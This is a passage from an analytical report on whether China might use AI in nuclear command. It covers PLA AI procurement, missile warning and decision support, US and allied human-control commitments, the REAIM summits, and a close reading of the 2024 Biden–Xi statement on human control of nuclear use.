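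The statement Xi agreed to covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Times reported that he had agreed to keep control of the weapons out of AI-powered systems, which comes close to a ban on AI in nuclear command. This broader description made the contradiction look greater than it is.

Wortzel's most persuasive point is that if people control some Chinese weapons and software controls others, an adversary could misjudge which is which in a crisis. The DF-26 missile, which he does not mention, shows how this could happen. The Department of War lists it among China's conventional weapons for hitting ships and land targets, but also says it would be well suited to carrying a low-yield nuclear warhead. If the PLA used AI to select targets and assign missiles for its conventional DF-26 units, US commanders watching a launcher move might not know whether it carried a conventional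 or nuclear warhead, or how much AI had influenced the decision to move it.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The PLA's requests for proposals are a better guide to its interests than its diplomacy, because it writes them for suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET researchers Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

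The researchers found the AI-related requests in a larger collection by searching for keywords and having a language model assess each document. The model also translated the requests and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large share of them, focusing on command, communications, cyber, intelligence and targeting, and checked the translations against the Chinese originals.

The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, to include data collection, virtual reality and hardware that may support AI, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. They do not count how many requests concern each military task. The documents are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so their interpretation is hard for outsiders to check.

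They describe no request about nuclear command, missile warning or the missile force. The requests for "early warning" concern disease outbreaks and people who have registered on risky websites, such as gambling sites. Another request is for a perimeter warning system with drones and intrusion alarms.

The absence of nuclear command from the PLA's public requests is only weak evidence that the PLA isn't interested. Probasco and colleagues had no access to classified requests. Many of the public ones had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA seems to have aimed them at companies outside its traditional defence industry. A military would be unlikely to buy a nuclear warning system that way. Secrecy may explain the absence, although the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive subjects, including algorithms for tracking satellites and tools for disrupting their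 signals.

Some of the PLA's requests could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. The PLA wanted systems to collect news, social media and business data from around the world and predict political tension, unrest and natural disasters from them. One request was for software to forecast the "future direction" of certain types of events, and another was for software to help commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad.

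Forecasts like these would influence how leaders interpreted a missile alert. Suppose Chinese leaders believe the chance of an American attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and an alert is 100 times more likely during a real attack than on any other day. By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, which raises the probability to about 1 percent. If they had already put the chance at 1 in 100 because of forecasting software, the same alert would raise it to about 50 percent, roughly Petrov's estimate in 1983. The numbers are invented, but they show how a program with no connection to any missile sensor could make a false alarm much more dangerous.

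Probasco and colleagues also worry that if China came to rely on software to interpret world events, the United States might have to change how it sends diplomatic and military signals. American officials would have to consider how Chinese officials would interpret a carrier's departure or a reassuring speech, and also guess how a program trained on news reports would classify it.

The PLA's sensor requests also included programs to strengthen weak signals, remove background clutter and combine data from different kinds of sensor, all of which a missile-warning network has to do. But the requests were mostly about finding ships, submarines, satellites and targets on the ground, and methods that work for those may not work for warheads.

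The PLA's interest in submarines could matter most for warning times. Missiles from a nearby US submarine would leave Chinese leaders only a few minutes to decide. If China could track the submarine, it would have some warning before a launch, but it might also mistake an ordinary patrol for preparation to attack. The requests don't establish that the PLA can do this, because they show what it wanted to buy and not what suppliers delivered. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting any of these systems.

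### Warning, decision support and launch

The strongest public evidence is about missile warning, but even that is indirect. If rule-based programs count as AI, China very likely already uses AI for missile warning, as other nuclear powers do.

The evidence that China has tried newer machine learning on missile-warning data is indirect. The Department of War says that China is investing in and fielding low-orbit satellites that detect and track objects automatically, but it mentions them in a passage on monitoring US and allied forces, not incoming missiles. China's Aerospace Force has access to the large warning radars, and it took a more prominent role in missile warning after a reorganisation in April 2024 placed it directly under the Central Military Commission. Given all this, along with the technical papers on missile tracking and the PLA's requests for similar tools, it would be surprising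 if nobody had tried machine learning on the warning data. But the Department of War does not say that anyone has, and a trial would fall far short of a system that leaders rely on.

The evidence that the PLA wants AI for decision support in general is much better. The Department of War states as fact that China is investing in it, and the procurement requests describe in some detail what the PLA wants. Neither source says these tools are for nuclear decisions.

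These programs may be hard to keep out of nuclear decisions, though. The Central Military Commission commands both conventional and nuclear forces, and the Department of War thinks that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear weapons to limit outside involvement in a conventional war. In a war over Taiwan, the same few people would be following the fighting and considering whether it might turn nuclear. If they had spent weeks using a program to understand what US forces were doing, they would probably keep using it when they considered nuclear weapons. This argument is stronger than one based on the phrase "every level of warfare" because it does not assume that the PLA planned to use the programs this way, but it is still an inference about how people would behave.

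Probasco and colleagues also say the PLA hopes decision-support tools will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. The Department of War reports that in March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders. He Weidong later disappeared from public view in Xi's anti-corruption campaign. Complaints like his could make software more attractive to Xi, although corrupt officers can also falsify the data it relies on.

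The evidence does not support the claim that China intends to let AI launch nuclear weapons. In the 2025 edition of its report, the Department of War accuses China of refusing to discuss almost any measure to reduce nuclear risks. The one exception it names is Beijing's affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Wortzel, who distrusts Beijing's promises, also reads China's nuclear position as a signal of restraint.

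He writes that AI systems increasingly require "rapid, decentralized responses", which the PLA's structure makes difficult because political commissars share authority with commanders. This argument could also support the opposite conclusion. If AI does favour decentralised decisions, a military that adopts it everywhere might come under pressure to loosen control of its nuclear weapons as well.

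But Probasco and colleagues note that decision-support systems can also centralise command. They describe a request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The Department of War describes precision warfare as a way to organise forces under a centralised command. Using AI this way would suit the party's control of nuclear weapons much better, but it could leave fewer people able to question a false alarm or refuse a mistaken order.

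## The commitment Washington asked for and how Beijing answered

The American request for a Chinese promise about AI and nuclear weapons goes back to at least 2021. That year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert panel that Congress created, published its final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission urged the US government to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It wanted the statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy.

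The promise would have required little change from the United States, because using nuclear weapons already required the president's explicit authorisation. The NSCAI admitted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still reduce the temptation to automate. It called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

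The situation is probably closer to what game theorists call an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, because the commission described states that would hold back if they were confident that others were holding back. Suppose a state values the outcome at 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if only it automates, 2 if both automate and 1 if only its rival does. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 1 + 3p on average and automating is worth 2 + p, so holding back is better once p is above one half. An unverifiable promise can help here, but only if the state receiving it believes it enough to raise its estimate of p. If automating alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Automating would then be worth 2 + 3p, which is higher than 1 + 3p for any p, so the promise would change nothing.

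The commission wrote that it was unclear whether Russia and China shared American concerns. It also noted that some leaders might give launch authority to a machine because they trusted it more than their subordinates, and that a political agreement was unlikely to change their minds.

The NSCAI thought AI should have a role in nuclear command, helping with early warning, launch detection and "multi-sensor fusion". Richter and Tom worry about the same kind of software when researchers with PLA links develop it.

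### The standard the United States set for itself

The US government later adopted a broader rule than the commission had proposed. On 29 July 2022, ahead of a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it submitted a joint paper with Britain and France, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" using the wording of the informing-and-executing standard, whereas the commission had addressed only who gives the order.

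The paper does not mention AI, and its rule would also cover a simple electronic device that fired missiles after losing contact with the capital. The three governments described the rule as long-standing policy and listed it among measures that the conference might endorse, so they were inviting others to adopt it as well as pledging to follow it themselves. They criticised Russia by name over Ukraine but did not name China.

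The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which the Pentagon published on 27 October 2022, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. The commitment therefore also covers an order to stop. The passage is part of a discussion of accidental and unauthorised launches, and it doesn't mention AI either.

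Alongside the promise, the U.S. Department of Defense wrote that American forces could withstand a first attack and did not depend on launching under fire, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time for "full deliberation". This helps explain why Washington could easily promise careful human involvement. The same promise would be harder for China to keep if it moved to launch on warning.

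The rule became specifically about AI on 24 October 2024, when the Biden White House issued its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) alongside a national security memorandum. The framework bars agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from the same critical actions. The ban appears in a list of prohibited uses that also includes unlawfully suppressing free speech.

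The ban covers using AI "with the intent or purpose to" remove the human, so it might not apply to a warning program that operators gradually stopped questioning. Officials can revise the framework through an interagency committee, and outsiders cannot enforce it in court.

Other parts of the framework deal with the gradual problem. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and develop ways to limit automation bias. The definition of high-impact AI includes software whose output is a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security. The White House did not list missile warning as an example, but the definition would be hard to read as excluding it.

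Strategic Command took the same position in its 2025 statement, quoted earlier: AI may support human decisions but not make them. The United States therefore never asked China to give up AI in nuclear command, and was not giving it up itself. But the joint paper, the posture review and the framework do not list the "critical" actions, so Washington was asking Beijing to accept a standard while leaving each government to decide which actions it covered.

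### A declaration that lost its nuclear clause

The first attempt to spread the standard widely came on 16 February 2023. At the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, the State Department published a draft Political Declaration on the military use of AI and invited other states to endorse it. The draft listed about a dozen best practices for all governments, whereas the three Western nuclear powers had earlier described only their own conduct. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* quotes one of the practices, that governments "should maintain human control and involvement" under the informing-and-executing standard.

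No other country publicly signed the draft, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS. China did endorse a different text at the same summit, a "call to action" about military AI. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in a journal of the American Society of International Law, records that 57 governments agreed on it. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

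The United States dropped the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration before formally launching it in November 2023. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". She said the United States removed it so that it would not become "a stumbling block" for states that wanted to endorse the rest.

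The final version has ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) includes the text with a commentary, and Steene worked on the text at the Pentagon. The measures include training people to resist automation bias and being able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended, both of which would be useful in a missile-warning centre. But a government could endorse all ten without promising anything specific about nuclear launch.

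The change did bring in signatures. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November, and more than 50 countries had signed by the following spring, but China had not.

This evidence does not show that China was responsible for the lost clause. Jenkins did not name the governments that had hesitated, and Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, attribute the change to US consultations with allies. Washington could have kept the clause and accepted fewer supporters, but in November 2023 Jenkins's department put wide support for the rest of the declaration first. Jenkins has also argued, in remarks published by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that even countries without nuclear weapons should adopt the norm, because it would become more real as more countries did so.

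### The talks of November 2023

US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for rare talks on arms control. Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart led the American side, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side. In *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described a "candid and constructive" discussion of subjects such as the NPT, cooperation among the five recognised nuclear powers, and export controls. The State Department, quoted in Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*, said it had stressed the need for Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risks.

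American officials later revealed three of their proposals, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). The United States wanted the two countries to notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and avoid dangerous encounters in space. None of these was about AI, so China's failure to respond to them was not a rejection of human control, though it is some evidence of how willing China was to hold nuclear talks in general.

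Expectations were much higher for the meeting between Biden and Xi nine days later in Woodside, near San Francisco. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, cited unnamed sources who said the presidents would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that a promise on nuclear weapons ought to be easy, since "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". But Matt Murray, another American official, said before the summit that he did not expect an agreement on AI.

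Murray was right. The White House announced that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and would pursue this through talks between the governments. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence report from China's state news agency, said only that the presidents had agreed to set up the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, called the result "modest" and found the Chinese account vaguer than the American one.

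It isn't clear that China refused to make the pledge, though its absence is sometimes read that way. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House was interested in engaging China on limits to AI in nuclear command, so the US probably did want a pledge. Neither government has said in its published account whether US negotiators at Woodside proposed wording for one, or whether Chinese negotiators rejected it. The newspaper's sources may simply have been too optimistic.

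### Dean's appeal and the Geneva meeting

The clearest public request came on 2 May 2024 from Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, during an online briefing for journalists in Asia. A reporter asked whether Washington would press Beijing for separate rules on human control in fast-moving cyber warfare, and Dean brought up nuclear weapons in his reply. According to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), he said that a decision to use them "would only be made by a human being" and that the United States "would never defer" it to AI. He added, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation."

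Dean said the United States had already made this commitment publicly with Britain and France. But in the 2022 paper, the three governments had promised human involvement in informing and executing the decision, as well as in making it. Dean's summary was closer to what the NSCAI had recommended in 2021. A Chinese official who heard only his summary could reasonably have concluded that one sentence about the final decision would satisfy Washington, when a commitment matching the 2022 paper would also cover China's warning centres and launch crews.

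This ambiguity makes China's silence harder to interpret. Liang and Kuramitsu do not report any Chinese reply to Dean. They give a third paraphrase of the American position, that humans should always be "in control of nuclear weapons", which could mean almost anything between the other two.

On 14 May, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for the AI talks their presidents had agreed to at Woodside. The day before, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority. The National Security Council's summary covered the two countries' "approaches to AI safety and risk management" and American complaints about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation criticised US restrictions on exporting the hardware needed for AI research, according to an Associated Press report that Liang and Kuramitsu cite.

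*Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a warmer account of in-depth discussions on AI risks and global governance. It also says that the second round did not take place as planned after Trump returned to office. Neither account shows that the delegations discussed a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

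The day after the Geneva meeting, Jenkins told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China had declined another round of arms control talks and had given no "substantive response" to the three proposals from November. The closest thing to a recorded refusal on AI itself is in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, which reports a White House disclosure that China had refused to commit to limits. This is an American account of what Beijing said in private, and it leaves unclear which version of the promise Beijing refused.

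### The suspension and the Seoul summit

On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended discussions with the US about a new round of arms control talks, and blamed continued US arms sales to Taiwan. It did not mention AI as a reason, but the decision removed the obvious place for nuclear experts from the two countries to discuss what "critical to informing and executing" might mean in practice.

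Nearly 100 countries attended the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The summit's Blueprint for Action restored the clause that Washington had removed from the Political Declaration, using the exact wording of the 2022 Western paper. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said afterwards that the delegation had presented China's principles for governing AI, but she did not explain why China had not endorsed the Blueprint.

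Press coverage made the Chinese position sound worse than it was. The blueprint was not binding, and governments could endorse it while using AI at every stage, as long as people stayed involved. Yet Fortune ran an AFP story under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), which suggests that China had rejected a ban. GZERO Media's quotation of the nuclear clause left out "critical to informing and executing", the words that make the clause cover more than the final decision.

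Still, Seoul is the best evidence from before November 2024 that China did not want to accept the American standard. Chinese officials attended, the wording was public, and dozens of other governments agreed to it.

### What Beijing offered instead

China had set out its views on military AI before any of these meetings. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper to a review conference of the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons, such as landmines. In the paper, as quoted by Lonergan, China recognised that AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage "global strategic balance and stability". American officials cite these dangers, among others, when they ask for human control of nuclear weapons.

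But China proposed different remedies. It wanted states to promise that military AI would never be "a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony", and it opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. "Hegemony" is Beijing's usual word for American dominance. The paper also called on each state to set up a way to hold humans accountable for military AI, so China was not against human responsibility in itself. Su and colleagues class the paper as a statement on military AI in general, separate from the few international texts that directly address nuclear weapons. China addressed the paper to a conference on conventional weapons, so it is not very surprising that it contains no nuclear pledge.

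China preferred to discuss no first use of nuclear weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper, excerpted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), restates its no-first-use policy and says China doesn't engage in nuclear arms races. By May 2024 Beijing had put a specific no-first-use proposal to other governments. Jenkins told senators that she knew of the proposal and that US agencies would have to consider it together. She also questioned how the policy fitted with China's nuclear buildup.

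Each government was promoting a promise that it said it already kept. From Beijing's point of view, the American clause has an obvious gap, because it would still allow a president to order the start of a nuclear war. A mutual no-first-use pledge would prohibit that. From Washington's point of view, no first use is a statement of intent China could abandon in a crisis, and it would not prevent a retaliatory launch caused by a false alarm. The two promises address different dangers, and a government could make both. But the United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to protect allies, so China's pledge would have restricted it much more than the American clause.

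Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that Beijing also preferred to negotiate in a UN expert group in Geneva, where decisions require consensus and any state can veto them. In 2023 China abstained when the General Assembly voted, by 164 to 5, to seek governments' views on autonomous weapons. It has supported a ban on such weapons in principle, but defines them as only those systems that run without any human oversight and cannot be switched off. That definition covers hardly any weapon a military would want to build. Given this record, Beijing might be willing to endorse human control if the wording was narrow enough.

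### Why China held back

The most alarming explanation, that China intends to automate its nuclear forces and did not want to promise otherwise, is weak when applied to the launch decision. The available PLA writing warns against automatic retaliation, and Xi agreed to the Lima statement about two months after Seoul.

Declining to sign a text on military AI is also poor evidence that a country plans to do what the text forbids. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that both countries declined to join the declaration at the 2026 military AI summit, and few people would infer from this that Washington was planning to let software launch its missiles.

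A narrower version of the theory, which is harder to dismiss, is that China might be willing to keep a person in control of the launch decision while leaving open how much of its warning system to automate. That would explain why it declined the broad wording in Seoul and accepted the narrow wording in Lima. But the American standard permits AI in warning systems, and the United States plans to use it there. China could have endorsed the broad wording and still built the same software, unless it wanted to remove people from warning altogether or feared that others would hold it to a stricter reading.

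Dislike of American texts explains more of the record. The table compares the four documents on offer at or around the two summits.

| Text | Origin | Nuclear clause | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | United States | Yes | Did not endorse; nor, publicly, did any other state |
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | Summit | No | Endorsed |
| Final Political Declaration, November 2023 | United States | No | Did not endorse |
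| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Summit, using the US-British-French clause | Yes | Did not endorse |

China did not join the final Political Declaration even though the text no longer included the nuclear clause, so nuclear weapons cannot have been its only objection. Zhao thinks that Beijing was trying to counter American efforts to set the rules, and that it regards "responsibility" as a politically loaded idea without an objective meaning. A Chinese expert whose views Geopolitechs summarised similarly attributed China's absence from the 2026 declaration to the vagueness of phrases like "responsible use". But China had endorsed the Hague call to action on "responsible" military AI, so the word alone was not enough to deter it.

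The Seoul summit is less conclusive because its blueprint included a clause that three Western nuclear powers had written. China may have objected to what the clause required or to who wrote it.

Secrecy probably mattered as well. States that endorse the Political Declaration agree to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, according to the text that Steene and Jenks reproduce. China's military, which says very little about its nuclear forces, would not welcome that. The informing-and-executing standard could also prompt awkward questions about which steps China considers critical and who performs them. It did not help that Dean and Jenkins combined their appeals on AI with demands for nuclear transparency and talks.

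But Dean asked only for a statement, and secrecy is a weaker explanation for withholding a single sentence than for avoiding talks. Britain, France and the United States made the promise without revealing anything about their launch procedures, and China could have done the same.

The remaining possibility is that China was bargaining. Just before Woodside, Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* quoted Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, as saying that Beijing wanted an AI working group in order "to complain about tech controls". The Chinese delegation did complain about the controls in Geneva six months later. When Beijing suspended nuclear talks in July, it likewise made them depend on American policy towards Taiwan. According to the Fudan University scholars, some American hawks go further and argue that China uses AI dialogue to slow US technology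 restrictions and gain time to catch up. The scholars themselves emphasise the risks that both countries want to avoid.

There is no public evidence that Beijing asked for anything in return for a promise of human control, so the idea that it was bargaining remains an inference from its behaviour in related talks. The timing is consistent with that inference. American officials had sought the pledge for years, and it was more useful to Xi at a summit with the president than as a reply to Dean's press briefing or as one of sixty signatures in Seoul. If the two presidents agreed the wording themselves, Xi could also avoid endorsing a text that Western governments had written without him.

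## What the November 2024 Biden–Xi statement settled and left open

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, about nine weeks before Biden left office. According to the White House readout, they affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments seem not to have signed a joint text. Each published its own readout, and differences between them affect how much Xi can be said to have accepted.

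### The English and Chinese versions

The Chinese readout, which Han and Yang wrote for Xinhua, ends a long sentence about the two governments' dialogue on AI with the clause 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, or roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". Taken alone, the clause could also mean that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which would be a broader claim.

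China's own English translation removes that doubt. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same phrase as the White House, except that it says the presidents "stressed" the need rather than "affirmed" it. The match suggests that diplomats agreed on the English wording beforehand, although the ministry's translators may have copied the American text.

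Both governments published the nuclear sentence, but the wording around it differs more. In the American readout, the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout contains neither point, though it keeps the milder language about international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

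Neither readout uses the words "artificial intelligence" in the nuclear sentence. The sentence appears among remarks about AI, so its subject is clear, but read literally it covers any machine, including a simple timer. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), mentions AI explicitly, describing "human control, instead of AI, over the decision". This wording is clearer but narrower, because a launch device built from ordinary electronics might not count as AI.

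Some other summaries have broadened the sentence. The body of Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) stayed close to it, referring to who makes decisions over use. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, by the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao, described a consensus that nuclear weapons are "always under human control", which would also cover storing and moving them. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) went furthest, reporting that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, a claim neither readout supports.

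### More than a year of negotiation

American officials had earlier wanted more than they got in Lima. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested requiring "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. That would have covered much more than the final decision to use the weapons.

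Joe Wang, the former official, had told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan later rejected that description. He wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, he wrote, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Talks with Washington on the subject would therefore separate Beijing from Moscow.

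If Sullivan's timing is right, the negotiation had begun by the Woodside summit. That makes it more likely that US officials raised some version of the promise there, but it does not show that they presented Xi with specific wording.

The Geneva talks of May 2024 made little progress. Four people who attended told the Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations, because Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in June a senior White House official disclosed that Beijing did not accept the American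 policy on AI and the use of nuclear weapons. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint.

Two months after Seoul, Xi agreed to the Lima sentence. When a reporter at Sullivan's briefing that day asked how Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied, "I can't speak to their decision-making" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Pressed again, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the journalists to "fill in the gaps".

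China may have agreed partly because the text had been narrowed to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Paul Dean had asked for little more than that in May and received no recorded answer, so Beijing must also have shifted, at least from silence to agreement.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe a smaller concession, arguing that each government already thought it wise to keep people in charge and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. This is compatible with Sullivan's account, since governments can easily spend a year arguing over whether to jointly state what each already believes. It would also explain why the agreed sentence would not have required either side to change anything.

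Almost all the explanations of Beijing's motives come from Americans, and no Chinese participant seems to have published an account of the talks. Sullivan told the Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. He also said that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed privately convinced that AI required some form of cooperation, though they considered it less urgent than he did.

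### What the two presidents settled

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made this statement before. He did not present it as a response to any Chinese plan. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat of someone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI was, he said, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." The long-term danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

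Sullivan's answer is useful evidence about what Washington believed. He could have declined to answer, but he offered the judgement that nobody was about to automate nuclear launch. He also had an incentive to make the Biden–Xi statement sound important, and describing an imminent danger would have done that better. His answer cannot rule out a Chinese automation programme, however, because he would have had reasons to keep it secret if US intelligence had found one.

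The statement settled China's public position that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Until then, Beijing had called for human accountability in military AI but had not publicly joined Washington in applying the idea to nuclear use. Xinhua published the statement in Chinese, so it also reached Chinese officers and weapons engineers, who would have to contradict Xi to propose automatic launch.

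Both governments could also repeat the statement or expand on it. "You need to start somewhere," Sullivan said of the choice to begin with a basic principle.

### Reading the sentence closely

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to maintain human control, which is weaker than a promise because it doesn't say who must maintain it. The Chinese word 应 ("should") is similarly weak. By contrast, the United States, Britain and France wrote in their 2022 joint paper that they "will maintain" human control. The word "maintain" also implies that humans are in control now, so neither president admitted that his country had anything to fix.

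The phrase "human control" doesn't specify whether a president, a general or a lieutenant makes the decision. It also doesn't distinguish between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that acts unless a person stops it. The Pentagon has used that distinction for other weapons since 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. A human is "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorise specific targets, and "on the loop" if the operator can only intervene to stop the weapon.

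Governments have discussed control in more detail for conventional weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a UN report of July 2024 that summarised states' views on autonomous weapons. Many of the conditions in the UN report are practical, for example that operators should have enough information about the system and the situation, be able to limit the system's targets and how long it is used, and be able to interrupt it. Biden and Xi adopted none of these conditions.

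"The decision to use" is the narrowest part of the sentence because it refers to a single decision at one moment. The sentence doesn't explicitly cover the many earlier choices by leaders that bring nuclear use closer, such as raising the alert level, fitting warheads to missiles or delegating launch authority, and it leaves out the decision to stop. "Use" could refer only to whether to fire, or also to how many weapons to fire and at which targets.

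Some governments without nuclear weapons object to wording like that of the Lima sentence for a different reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments have worried in closed meetings that a focus on human control might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The table compares the Lima sentence with the informing-and-executing standard.

| | Lima statement | Informing-and-executing standard |
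|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Leaders "affirmed the need" | Washington, London and Paris "will maintain" it |
| Human role | "Control" | "Control and involvement", or a human "in the loop" |
| Warning and advice before the decision | Not covered | All actions critical to informing the decision |
| The decision itself | Covered | Assumes that a government or president decides |
| Carrying out the order | Not covered | All actions critical to executing the decision |
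| Ending nuclear use | Not covered | Covered in the 2022 US posture review |
| Chinese support | Yes, from Xi | China declined to endorse it in Seoul |

The Lima statement covers only human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader standard regulates the steps before and after that decision, on the assumption that a human makes it. A government that wanted to protect every step would probably want both.

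### Five cases

Here, a sentence that only affirms a need "forbids" the actions that would plainly contradict it, though it cannot legally forbid anything.

The text forbids an AI system from firing without approval, because no human would have made the decision, however "control" is defined. A system that launched at the end of a countdown unless an officer cancelled it would be a slightly harder case, because its designers could argue that the officer had control. But the software would have decided to fire, and the officer would only have failed to object, perhaps because communications had failed. The informing-and-executing standard also forbids a launch without human involvement.

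The statement permits a leader to approve retaliation within minutes of a false attack warning from AI, because a human still makes the decision. Under the earlier estimate, a US submarine 3,000 kilometres from the silos would leave four minutes for judgement and decision. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force whom Su and colleagues quote, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons landed. A leader might have time to approve or reject retaliation but not to find out why the software had raised the alarm.

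The best argument that the text forbids this relies on a demanding definition of control. Under the UN report's conditions, a leader who had false information and could not recall the missiles would not really be in control. Chinese experts recognise the problem. Lu Chuanying, formerly at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, has written that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and create doubt in an emergency. But neither president accepted the UN report's definition, and it would be hard to read it into one short sentence.

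The broader standard would help only if the warning staff did more than forward the alert. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* says that, in practice, a human in the loop has meant that a person will "verify and analyze the information" from the command system.

Neither text addresses the use of AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, argues in an article for the Arms Control Association that this AI will also influence nuclear decisions, and that leaders may not know it has done so. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems, and many other systems feed into them.

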